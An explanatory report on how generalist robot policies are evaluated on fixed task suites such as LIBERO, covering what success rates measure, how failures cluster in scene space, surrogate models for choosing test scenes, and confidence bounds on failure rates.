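# Evaluating robot policies on fixed task suites and detecting sparse, clustered failures

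## What does a success rate on a fixed task suite measure?

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that picks the next movement based on current sensor readings. Many research groups now train *generalist robot policies*, which are learned controllers meant to carry out many tasks in many settings, usually from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is one type of generalist policy. Developers make it by taking a neural network that has already learned from images and text and training it further to output robot actions.

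Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe robot control as a closed loop in which each action changes the surroundings and therefore what the cameras see next. A small early error can leave the gripper in a position the policy has never encountered. Testers can't measure how well a policy handles this from recorded images, so they have the robot attempt the task many times and count how often it succeeds.

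A *scene* is the complete starting configuration of a trial, including object positions, lighting, camera position and the pose of the arm. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a given scene, which the tester scores as success or failure, or sometimes on a graded scale. A *fixed task suite* is a published set of tasks, starting scenes and scoring rules that everyone uses for every policy. The usual result is a success rate, which estimates how often the policy fails across the test scenes but doesn't show in which ones.

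### One evaluation from start to finish

The most familiar benchmark of this kind is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated tabletop environment for studying whether robots keep old skills while they learn new ones. Others have since used it as a general test of VLA models, normally with four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. The table has two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location, such as between the plate and the ramekin.

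Liu and colleagues define a task by a probability distribution over starting states and a goal predicate, a function that returns 1 if the state meets the goal and 0 otherwise. A text file for each task lists where each object may start. In the drawer task they print as an example, the bowl can start anywhere in a 5 by 5 cm square, and its orientation never changes.

Evaluators normally use the 50 starting states that LIBERO ships with for each task, rather than drawing new positions from those squares. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues) found that each state is a row of numbers for the MuJoCo physics simulator, 92 of them in LIBERO-Spatial: a clock time, the positions of all joints and objects, and their velocities, which are all zero. Only the positions differ between the 50 rows, and not by much. In LIBERO-Spatial, the target object's starting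 points spread over about 2.9 cm on average. The camera, the lights and the wording of the instruction stay the same.

The Hugging Face user uryzhpi has posted a copy of a script from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the VLA models π0 and π0.5. In this script, trial number *i* loads stored state number *i*. The simulator drops the objects onto the table, so the arm does nothing for ten time steps while they settle. The policy then receives two camera images, the arm's pose and the instruction, and returns a short sequence of actions. The arm carries out five of them before the policy gets new images. This repeats until the simulator detects that the goal has been met or 220 steps have passed (the longest human demonstration for this suite took 193).

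The scoring is crude. A rollout in which the arm shoves the ramekin aside before placing the bowl counts the same as a clean one, and a rollout cut short by a software error counts as a failure.

Ten tasks with 50 trials each make 500 rollouts. The script divides successes by rollouts, so each rollout is worth 0.2 percentage points. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) lists the same settings, including the random seed, so they have become something of a convention. The original convention, from Liu and colleagues, was 20 rollouts per task with a limit of 600 steps.

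*NF-VLA* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a new VLA model under the 50-trial protocol, using every stored state once. The model succeeded in 487 of 500 rollouts (97.4%) on LIBERO-Spatial and in 1,967 of 2,000 (98.35%) across all four suites. These percentages do not show which rollouts failed, but the paper also reports that 11 of the 33 failures occurred in two tasks that involve a drawer. The model therefore failed in 11% of the 100 rollouts of those two tasks and in about 1.2% of the other 1,900.

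### From single scenes to a failure rate

Some notation makes it easier to state what the percentage estimates. *Scene space* is the set of all scenes under consideration, with one dimension for each factor that can vary: two for the bowl's position on the table, one for the brightness of a lamp, several for the placement of the camera, and so on. Write *x* for one scene, and *p(x)* for the probability that the policy fails in a rollout from *x*. The *test distribution* *q(x)* is the probability distribution from which the test scenes come. The failure rate is the average of *p(x)* over that distribution,

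F = ∫ p(x) q(x) dx,

and the *success rate* is 1 − F. For LIBERO-Spatial the integral shrinks to a plain average over 500 stored points, and the published score is an estimate of that average from one rollout per point. (Confidence bounds, which come later, tell how far such an estimate may be off.)

A robot's owner cares about average success over the *deployment distribution*, the probability distribution of the scenes the robot meets in use. Hardly anyone knows this distribution exactly. The policy's function *p(x)* stays the same, but the average for a home or factory weights it differently from the test average. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gives a case where only the weighting changed. π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts with the standard set-up and in 75.2% with the camera in a different position.

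### Two policies with the same score

A policy can succeed in a scene on one run and fail in the same scene on another. One reason is that many policies use random numbers. For example, the model of Deng and colleagues starts from random noise each time it generates a sequence of actions. The simulator can contribute too. According to a comment in the script that uryzhpi posted, the random seed seems to shift objects slightly even when the starting state is fixed. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* notes that a faster way of resetting the simulator does not reproduce the full reset bit for bit.

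The effect on scores is usually modest. The model card *pi05 fm libero* gives results for one version of π0.5 under three seeds: 98.5% on LIBERO-Spatial with a spread of 0.3 points, and 93.3% on the Long suite with a spread of 0.7. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran released models and compared their results with the published ones. π0.5 scored 98.8% on LIBERO-Spatial both times, while the older π0 fell from 95.8% to 92.8% on the Goal suite. Small differences in software may explain part of such a gap. The matching π0.5 scores each mean six failures in 500, but they don't show whether the same six scenes failed.

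An invented example shows why that last point matters. Policy A fails 2% of the time in every scene. Policy B always fails in 2% of scenes and never fails in the rest, and the scenes where it fails are clustered, for example in kitchens where low sun falls on a glossy counter. Both policies have a success rate of 98%. Suppose 1,000 people each own a kitchen, each kitchen counts as one scene, and the kitchens follow the test distribution.

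| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | 0.02 everywhere | 1 in 2% of scenes, 0 elsewhere |
| Expected failures in 500 random scenes, one rollout each | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a second try fails after a first failure in the same scene | 2% | 100% |
| Expected scenes, out of 500, that fail in both of two rollouts | 0.2 | 10 |
| Owners, out of 1,000, for whom every attempt fails | practically none | about 20 |

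An owner of policy A can try again after a failure, but for about 20 owners of policy B trying again never helps, and the advertised 98% success rate is no use to them.

A *failure region* is a connected part of scene space in which the policy fails with high probability. Of the two policies here, only B has one. Failures are *sparse* when their total probability under the stated distribution is small, as it is for both policies. They are *clustered* when they lie close together in scene space, so that one failure makes others nearby more likely. Only B's failures are clustered. Sparseness depends on the distribution, so B's failures are not sparse for somebody whose kitchen lies inside its failure region.

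One rollout per scene cannot distinguish the two policies. If a failure scores 1 and a success scores 0, a single result from a freshly drawn scene has variance F(1 − F), which is 0.0196 for either policy. This variance is the sum of the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is chance within a scene, and the variance of p(x) across scenes. Policy A's variance comes entirely from chance within scenes, and policy B's comes entirely from differences between scenes, but one result per scene gives only the sum. A tester can separate the two parts by running every scene twice, which doubles the number of rollouts, but the usual LIBERO protocol does not do this.

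If policy A runs the same 500 stored scenes repeatedly, its score varies by about 0.6 points between runs. Policy B's score stays the same because the same scenes fail each time. If the stored file contains no scene from the failure region, B scores 100% on every run. A score that barely changes between seeds is therefore evidence only about the 500 stored scenes, not the scenes in between. The 0.3-point spread in *pi05 fm libero* could easily be misread as evidence about those other scenes. Chance within scenes alone would produce a spread of about 0.5 points at that success rate, and three runs are too few to interpret the difference.

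### Where the test scenes come from

Test designs differ in who or what picks the scenes. LIBERO uses a stored file that everyone shares. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, the guide to a training framework, describes the trial number as only an index into that file, and one full pass covers every pair of task and trial. SimplerEnv, another simulated suite, has 24 official arrangements of objects for each of the four tasks that Li and colleagues ran. A shared file makes comparisons cleaner because two policies face the same scenes, so neither can get a harder set by chance. However, the test distribution then consists only of those scenes.

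The stored scenes can also contain errors from when they were generated. LIBERO-Object declares a 5 by 5 cm square of starting positions for each target object, but Allada and colleagues found that in six of its ten tasks, all 50 stored states put the target at a single point. They then wrote a controller that receives no camera image and uses the task number to look up the average stored target position, then reaches there. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the stored scenes, but in only 10 of 30 when the target's position was drawn from the declared square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 new scenes when given the target's true position, so the lower score was not simply due to the new scenes being harder. This shows that a controller can score well on stored scenes without camera input, but the test covered one task and one hand-built controller, and the paper does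 not claim that any trained policy uses this shortcut.

If each test draws new random scenes from a generator instead of reusing a single fixed point, the share of failures estimates the failure rate over the generator's whole range. However, two laboratories will get different scenes, so part of any difference between their scores is due to chance. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated suite of 50 tasks, has both a clean condition and one with randomized scenes. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 100 trials per task in each, with average success rates of 88.02% in clean scenes and 88.10% in randomized ones. Although the averages are nearly equal, results on individual tasks changed in both directions. From clean to randomized scenes, success at hitting a block with a hammer fell from 100% to 94%, while success at putting a can in a basket rose from 72% to 77%.

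In tests on a physical robot, a person often sets up the scene and resets it after each rollout, so no one can write down the test distribution. The operator may place objects where the arm reaches comfortably or may choose difficult positions, and the success rate depends on that choice. Recording the scene is a partial remedy. Li and colleagues measured their robot's starting configuration before each matched trial and started the simulator from those measurements.

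### How high the scores stand in late 2026

Success rates on LIBERO now have little room to improve. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists 75.1% for Octo and 76.5% for OpenVLA, both from 2024, compared with 98.1% for X-VLA and 98.5% for ACoT-VLA, both from 2026. *UniFS* (2026) reports 98.3% on average and 99.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, which is two failures in 500. The model in *TurboVLA* succeeded in all 500 rollouts of the Object suite.

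The order among the leading policies means very little. X-VLA and ACoT-VLA differ by eight successes in 2,000 rollouts, whereas π0 had 36 fewer successes than its published score when Li and colleagues reran it.

Success rates on other suites are much lower. In RoboCasa365, which tests household tasks that require both moving around and handling objects, the best of the four policies that Li and colleagues ran completed about 24% of its rollouts. The high scores on LIBERO also fall when its scenes are changed. Deng and colleagues ran the model that had scored 98.35%, without further training, on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered versions of the same tasks. It succeeded in 72.6% of them, so its failure rate rose from 1.65% to 27.4%.

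## Where in scene space do robot policies fail?

The higher failure rate on LIBERO-Plus doesn't show whether the failures are scattered among the successes or clustered in a few kinds of scene. To find out, a tester can vary a few factors in regular steps, run the policy at every combination and record each result. On a real robot, this takes about a working week for one set of tasks.

### A complete map of three tasks

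Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, made such a map for π0. They fine-tuned the released model on 120 to 160 demonstrations for each of three tasks with a UR5e arm: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and lifting the lid off a pot to drop a green block inside.

The scenes varied the object's position on an 11 by 11 grid on the table, the table's height (1, 2 or 3 inches above a reference level) and the scene camera's position (behind, to the right, or in between). Every combination would give 1,089 scenes per task. However, the arm could reach only 86 to 93 of the 121 grid positions, depending on the table height, and in the third task the pot and the block could not overlap. This left 804 scenes for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third, or 2,331 in total. Each trial took about a minute, including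 setup for the next scene, so all of them took roughly 39 hours. The lighting, the orientation of the objects and the arm's starting position stayed the same, so the map covers only a small part of scene space.

The training demonstrations covered only part of this grid. They all came from two diagonally opposite quarters of the table, table heights of 1 and 3 inches, and the rear and right-hand cameras. The other two quarters, the 2-inch height and the in-between camera were new to the policy.

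Liao and colleagues also used a graded score. The cup task, for example, is scored from 0 to 3 in half-point steps, with 1 point for moving within 5 cm of the cup, 2 for grabbing it and 3 for setting it upright. The map therefore shows both where the policy fails and how far it gets before failing.

### What the map shows

The policy's scores depended most on where the object stood, slightly less on the camera and least on the table height. Liao and colleagues warn that this ranking depends on how much they changed each factor. The new quarters of the table were about 6 inches from the trained ones, and the new camera was about 2.5 feet from the trained cameras, but the new table height was only 1 inch from the trained heights. A wider range of heights might have changed the ranking.

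When two factors changed at once, the loss in score was roughly the sum of the two separate losses. A subset of the pot task, covering the left half of the table, shows an exception. These are the average scores there, out of 6:

| | Table height 1 | Table height 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | 3.43 | 4.06 |
| Right-hand camera | 1.00 | 3.83 |

All four cells use heights and cameras from the training data. If the effects of camera and height added up, the lower left cell would score about 3.2. It scored 1.00, which means that on average the arm only got close to the lid. Varying the camera at height 3 would have shown a drop of 0.23 points, and varying the height with the rear camera would have shown a drop of 0.63, but neither test would have revealed the failure in the lower left cell.

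Low scores do gather in particular parts of this grid, but we can be less sure about any individual failure on the map because each scene has only one trial. Liao and colleagues treat the policy's randomness as negligible, since it behaved consistently when they repeated trials in the same scene. However, the error of every prediction model they fitted levelled off above zero, and they name the policy's randomness and inconsistent scoring by the human operators as possible reasons. Chance could explain an isolated failure surrounded by successes, as with policy A in the earlier example, but it is a much less likely explanation for a whole block of low scores.

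### Drawing the map from fewer trials

Few testers will spend 39 hours on three tasks. The purpose of the full map was to check whether a *surrogate model* could reproduce it from about 100 trials per task. A surrogate model is a statistical model that uses the policy's results in tested scenes to predict its results in untested ones.

One such model is the *Gaussian process*. It treats the scores in all scenes as random quantities that are correlated with each other, with a stronger correlation the closer two scenes are. Liao and colleagues use the covariance function

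k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²),

where *xᵢ* is the value of factor *i* in scene *x*, σ² is the overall variance of the scores and ℓᵢ is the *length-scale* of factor *i*. After some trials, the model gives every scene a predicted score m(x) and a variance v(x), which expresses how uncertain the prediction is:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here *y* is the vector of scores so far, *K* is the matrix of covariances between the tested scenes, *k(x)* is the vector of covariances between scene *x* and each tested scene, *s²* is the noise variance of a single trial, and *I* is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and trials near *x* usually get the most weight.

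The length-scale expresses the assumption of clustering. If a tester has run one trial, which scored 1 point below average, and σ² is 1 and *s²* is 0.1, the formulas give a predicted shortfall of exp(−r²)/1.1 and a variance of 1 − exp(−2r²)/1.1, where *r* is the distance from that trial divided by the length-scale.

| Distance from the failed trial | Predicted shortfall (variance), length-scale 6 inches | Predicted shortfall (variance), length-scale 1 inch |
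|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 0.88 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.88) |
| 3 inches | 0.71 (0.45) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| 6 inches | 0.33 (0.88) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| 12 inches | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |

With a length-scale of 6 inches, one failure makes failure seem more likely across a good part of the table. With a length-scale of 1 inch, it barely changes the prediction for a scene 3 inches away, so a tester would need trials all over the table to find where the policy fails. After each round of trials, Liao and colleagues choose the length-scales that make the observed scores most probable, rather than setting them by hand. Each factor has its own length-scale, which is long if the factor hardly affects the score.

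### Choosing the next trial

The surrogate can also guide the order of the trials. Liao and colleagues fitted a model to results from 30 random scenes, used a rule to choose the next scene, added its result and refitted, continuing up to 100 trials. They looked up each result in the full map instead of running the robot again, so they could repeat the whole procedure many times.

The simplest rule picks the scene with the greatest variance v(x). A related rule picks the scene whose result would most reduce the total variance over all scenes, so it avoids using trials on unusual scenes with few neighbours.

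Another rule picks scenes with the greatest *expected information gain*, which is the total uncertainty about a scene's result minus the part that would remain even if the tester knew the right model. Suppose four versions of a model predict success or failure in a scene. If each version gives success a probability of 50%, a trial there can't show which version is right, because they all make the same prediction. If two versions predict certain success and two predict certain failure, the average prediction is also 50%, but a single trial rules out two of them. This rule therefore avoids scenes where the result is uncertain only because the policy is erratic.

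With the rules, the surrogate typically needed 20 to 40 fewer of the 100 trials to match the lowest prediction error reached with random choice. By a second measure, which also accounts for how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, the saving was 50 to 65 trials. The results also varied less from run to run, which is useful to someone who can do only one run. The best combination overall was information gain with an ensemble of four small neural networks in place of the Gaussian process.

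At a minute per trial, 20 to 40 trials take less than an hour per task, and Liao and colleagues call uniform random testing a strong baseline. In their comparison, the random trials also fed a surrogate model, so much of the benefit comes from having a model at all. Random testing may also do well because the formula for v(x) contains the positions of the tested scenes but not their scores *y*. Apart from the refitting of the length-scales, the greatest-variance rule therefore picks the same scenes whether the policy fails or succeeds in them. It spreads trials over scene space, as random choice does, but more evenly.

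This is reasonable for Liao and colleagues' aim of predicting the score everywhere. They considered giving extra weight to scenes with large losses but rejected this because coverage would be too uneven. Someone who only wants to find failures may well prefer uneven coverage.

A smooth surrogate can also hide a small failure region. If the success rate declines gradually across most of the table, the fitted length-scale will be long and the model will assign low variance to the gaps between trials. A patch of failures that fits inside one of these gaps will change neither the predicted success rate nor the variance.

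### Sharing information between tasks

A tester with many tasks can ask whether failures in one predict failures in another. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate model that predicts the distribution of results for a given policy and task. The model encodes each task's written description numerically. At first, these encodings grouped tasks by their nouns, so that picking up a cup looked more like pushing a cup than like picking up a ball. The researchers therefore gave the verb a weight of 0.8 and the full description 0.2.

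The researchers replayed existing results, including those of 5 policies on 81 real-robot tasks and 10 policies on 50 simulated ones. Encodings of the task descriptions predicted results better than random codes did, so tasks with similar descriptions tend to share successes and failures. This fits the earlier case from Deng and colleagues, in which two drawer tasks accounted for a third of all failures. But encodings that the researchers had tuned on the complete results did better still, so the wording captures only part of what the tasks have in common.

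Anwar and colleagues choose the next trial by dividing its expected information gain by a term that grows with the effort of switching tasks, because a new task can mean rearranging the whole table. For the same total effort, this rule clearly beat random choice at estimating the average result for each policy and task, but was only marginally better at estimating the full distribution of results. The distribution matters more for rare failures, since an average gives little information about the worst results. Their surrogate model also has no input for object positions, so it can identify a task where a policy does poorly but not the part of the table where it does so.

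### Concentrating trials near the boundary

If failures form regions, a tester could first find their rough outlines and then run the remaining trials along their edges. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tried this in simulation with a scripted pick-and-place controller rather than a learned policy. The scenes varied in eight ways, including the object's mass, size and friction, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joints.

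In the first stage, a Franka arm ran 10,000 scenes spread evenly over the whole range, and a UR5e arm ran another 10,000. Kim then divided the range of each continuous factor into ten bins and kept the bins in which the Franka succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. In the second stage, the Franka ran 10,000 more scenes inside the box that these bins define.

The second stage added little. Kim fitted a logistic regression that predicts failure from the scene and measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.780 while the Franka data doubled. Kim credits the focused sampling, but did not compare it with adding another 10,000 evenly spread scenes, which might have done as well. The two values also seem to come from different sets of scenes, and the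 AUC depends on how easy it is to tell failures from successes in a given set.

Kim also reports that 31.1% of the second-stage trials fell in the zone of 30% to 70% success, and calls this a moderate improvement. But the paper estimates that even sampling within the same narrowed ranges would put about 40% of trials in that zone, so the focused trials did worse on this measure. This may be because the method bins each factor separately. A bin for mass averages over all levels of friction, so a box built from such bins fits poorly around a boundary that depends on both.

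The simple regression may also have learned most of what it could from the first 10,000 trials, because a model with about nine coefficients cannot fit a winding boundary however many trials it gets.

### Why failures sit together

The most obvious cause is a gap in the training data. The new quarters of the table in Liao and colleagues' map are a gap that the researchers created on purpose, but gaps also arise unintentionally. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in 1,000 simulated indoor scenes where other objects surround the target. Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more objects close by as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost all of the drop came from policies reaching for the wrong object.

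All these policies were trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. Guru and colleagues used an AI model to count the objects near the target in 396 randomly chosen DROID episodes and found four or more in only about 18% of them. They suggest that this shortage of crowded scenes, rather than the design of any one policy, explains most of the failures.

Guru and colleagues' best evidence is that policies of different designs succeeded in the same scenes. If three of the policies had succeeded independently, we would expect all three to succeed in 5.5 of the 1,000 scenes, but they did so in 38. Still, this only shows that some scenes are easier for all three policies, and their shared training data is one possible reason. A modular planning system tested in the same study had nearly twice the success rate of the best policy, but it also got much worse with clutter, so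 crowded scenes are probably harder for any robot, whatever it has trained on.

To test the training-gap explanation more directly, Liao and colleagues collected new demonstrations for 24 scenes where the policy had failed at the pot task, then retrained it. Scores rose by 1.85 points with the right-hand camera at height 3, but by only 0.36 in the weak cell, with the same camera at height 1. When they used the surrogate to choose the scenes instead, most came from height 1, yet the weak cell gained only 0.08. The policy also did much worse overall at height 1 than at height 3, despite equal numbers of demonstrations. More data helped almost everywhere they added it, but something else keeps this part of scene space difficult, and they don't know what it is.

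The limits of the arm's reach produce clusters of failures that no training will remove. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) moved objects at random in two simple simulated tasks and estimated that successes were most concentrated about 0.5 m from the robot's base, which they attributed to reach. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of rollouts when objects stayed within 20 cm of their usual place, but in 62.5% when they could be up to 30 cm away. If the positions were spread evenly over the area, the success rate in the outer ring would have been a little over a third, though the samples are too small for an exact figure.

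Kim's scripted controller has no training data, so gaps in training data can't explain its failures. In a workspace centred about 0.5 m away, it succeeded in 9.6% of scenes with a UR3e arm, which reaches 0.50 m, and in 74.3% with the similar UR5e, which reaches 0.85 m.

Objects can also hide the target. Guru and colleagues used a planner with full knowledge of each scene to discard any scene that the robot could not complete, so unreachable targets do not explain the failures. The best policy picked up the target in 18.0% of scenes with objects around it and in 14.0% with objects on top of it. When the target was inside a drawer or similar container, all five policies failed in all 500 scenes. Hidden targets cluster because a box that blocks the camera's view from one position usually blocks it from neighbouring positions.

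Lastly, physical contact has thresholds. A gripper holds an object if friction can support its weight and drops it if not, so a small change in the surface can turn success into failure for a whole range of objects. In Kim's simulations, the Franka succeeded in less than 10% of scenes at the lowest friction and in more than 70% above a friction coefficient of 0.8. Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the success rate is 50%, where *m* is the mass in kilograms:

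μ\*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg (the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula). The controller usually fails in one large connected region of scenes below this curve. The UR5e had a suction gripper and never dropped an object in transit, but it also failed more often with heavy objects. So the shape of a failure region can depend on the gripper as much as on the control software.

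### How to measure clustering

A coloured map can mislead, because people readily see clusters in random dots. *Spatial autocorrelation* puts a number on the impression by comparing each scene with its neighbours. The usual statistic is Moran's I,

I = (n / W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where *yᵢ* is the result in scene *i*, *ȳ* is the average over all *n* scenes, *wᵢⱼ* is 1 if scenes *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of all the *wᵢⱼ*. Values well above zero mean that similar results sit next to each other. If position has no influence, the expected value is −1/(n − 1), which is almost zero.

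Suppose a policy fails in 9 of the 121 scenes on an invented 11 by 11 grid, or 7.4%. If the failures form a 3 by 3 block away from the edge, on average two thirds of a failure's neighbours are also failures, and Moran's I is about 0.70. If no two failures are neighbours and none is on the edge, I is about −0.10. The success rate is 92.6% in both cases. To check whether a high I could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the results over the grid a few thousand times and count how often I is at least as high.

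Another measure is the fitted length-scale of a Gaussian process, which works with scattered trials as well as a full grid. Results carry over to neighbouring scenes if the length-scale is several grid steps, but not if it is shorter than one step. This measure requires more assumptions, though. The model of Liao and colleagues uses one length-scale per factor across all of scene space, so it cannot describe a policy whose success rate declines smoothly on one side of the table and drops sharply on the other. For a factor such as camera position, the length-scale also depends on how the tester assigns numbers to the three positions.

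Both measures respond to broad trends as well as to small pockets of failure. If the policy fails throughout one half of the table, the value of *I* will be high, even though those failures are not sparse. Neither measure can detect clusters smaller than the spacing between trials.

Liao and colleagues give indirect but fairly good evidence for clustering, though they publish neither a spatial autocorrelation nor their fitted length-scales. A surrogate can predict untested scenes only if nearby scenes behave alike, and theirs predicted them from 100 trials. In the cup task, they used it to pick scenes, tested or not, with a low predicted score and high confidence. These scenes averaged 0.23 out of 3 in the full map, compared with about 0.5 for all the scenes in that part of the experiment.

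### When failures are almost everywhere

Some recent results don't look like pockets of failure at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, ran 30 policies on 12 simulated tasks designed to test generalization. Half of the rollouts used a standard scene like those in the training data. The other half changed the background, the lighting and the objects all at once and added up to 25 objects as clutter. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress:

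| Policy | Standard scenes | Randomized scenes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 92.9% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67.2% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72.2% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83.0% |
| π0 | 7.18 | 0.71 | 90.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that randomization causes a "broad performance collapse" rather than failures in a few isolated hard cases. Human operators who controlled the simulated robot succeeded in about 88% of the rollouts in these tasks, so most of the scenes can be solved. In RoboLab, success rates also fell for most policies as Yang and colleagues added objects to the scene, although π0.5 still completed some tasks in heavy clutter. Work on Q-DEG, a search method discussed later, also found that policies fail nearly everywhere when scenes come from the full range.

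This is evidence against the idea that failures are always rare and local. Chen and colleagues report a collapse in nearly every policy, but they compare two averages per policy and do not map which scenes fail. A score of 5.82 could therefore mean slight progress in every scene, or full success in about 6% of scenes and none elsewhere. The 38 joint successes in the tests of Guru and colleagues suggest that when conditions are hard, successes cluster in small parts of a space where the policy mostly fails.

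A policy that tolerates most changes to any single factor can still fail in most scenes when many factors change together. Suppose a policy succeeds only when each of eight factors is within the middle 70% of its range. A test that varies one factor and leaves the others at their usual values gives a success rate of 70%. A test that varies all eight independently gives 0.7⁸, or about 6%. In this example, the scenes where the policy succeeds form a single box, and whether failures look rare or common depends on how far outside the box the tester draws scenes.

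Whether lighting causes failures depends on the policy as much as on the range. Yang and colleagues' table shows that π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of rollouts under varied lighting. The older π0 succeeded in 70% of rollouts in dim light but failed every one with moving shadows or overexposed light. Yang and colleagues describe their policies as robust to lighting and give the 90% to 100% range for them, but this isn't true of π0.

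Kim's experiments show how strongly the range matters. On a fixed list of 68 scenes, a scripted controller for the Franka arm succeeded every time. Over the full range of the eight factors, scripted control of the same arm succeeded in 33.3% of scenes, and only 0.35% of the parameter combinations had a success rate of 70% or more. On the same 68 scenes, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65% on LIBERO-Spatial failed every time. This may be partly due to how Kim connected the model to a new simulator. The scripted controller probably doesn't use the camera images, so its perfect score may not rule this out.

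A good policy can fail rarely in familiar scenes but often across a wider range of scenes. A claim that failures are sparse means little unless it specifies both the policy and the range of scenes.

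## How likely is a random set of test scenes to miss a failure region?

Liao and colleagues needed 2,331 trials for their map of π0. Most evaluations use far fewer scenes, so a policy can have a failure region that contains none of the test scenes. The chance of this depends on the number of scenes and the probability that a random scene falls in the region.

### The chance of a miss

Suppose a policy always fails in one region and never fails elsewhere. Let *p*, without the *x*, be the probability that a scene from the test distribution lies in that region. One random scene misses the region with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws *n* scenes independently, all of them miss it with probability

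(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the region | Chance that 50 scenes all miss it | Chance that 500 scenes all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

To have a 95% chance of hitting the failure region at least once, the tester needs 299 random scenes if each scene has a 1% chance of landing in the region, and 2,995 if that chance is 0.1%.

The two values near 60% are almost equal because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, so the chance of a miss depends almost entirely on the product *np*. If a suite has ten tasks with 50 random scenes each, a region that covers 1% of the scenes in one task makes up only 0.1% of the whole suite. The 500 rollouts miss it about 60% of the time, because only 50 of them are in that task.

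A policy may sometimes succeed inside the failure region. If a random scene falls in the region with probability *p*, and the policy fails there with probability *f*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* scenes is (1 − *pf*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, *f* = 50% and 500 scenes, this chance is 8.2%, compared with 0.7% if the policy always fails in the region.

### What a perfect score rules out

The same formula shows what a tester can conclude from *n* rollouts without a failure. If the true failure rate were *F*, a perfect score would have a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *F* gives the *zero-failure bound*,

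F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy succeeds in every rollout, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8% for 50 rollouts and 0.6% for 500. A policy with a higher failure rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20, so the tester can reject higher rates with 95% confidence. Saying that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound would also require an assumption, made before the test, about how common bad policies are.

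Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 6% for 50 rollouts and 0.6% for 500.

If the policy fails *k* times, the tester can use the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. Its upper end *U* is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end *L* is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

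Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* rollouts. If there are no failures, *L* is 0. Ten failures in 500 rollouts give an interval from 1.0% to 3.6%. No failures in 500 give an interval from 0 to 0.74%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the zero-failure bound because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, instead of 5% on one side. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, and usually in somewhat more.

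These bounds are wide at the trial counts common on physical robots. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on real-robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition were most common and that none of the papers gave a confidence interval. After 10 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the true failure rate is still 26%, and after 20 it is 14%.

Arkhangelskiy calculates that measuring a success rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials. The paper's formula gives about 320 at that rate, and 380 is closer to the number for a rate of 50%. Most of the 13 papers used far fewer trials than either number.

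### Clustering does not change the chance of seeing a failure

For a given failure rate, the shape and position of the failure regions do not affect the chance that random test scenes miss them all. A random scene produces a failure with probability *F*, the average over the test distribution of p(x), the probability of failure in scene x. If the scenes are drawn independently, the chance of no failure in *n* rollouts is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, whether the failures form one region, form twenty regions or are scattered at random. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) make the same observation about random software tests in *Adaptive Random Testing*.

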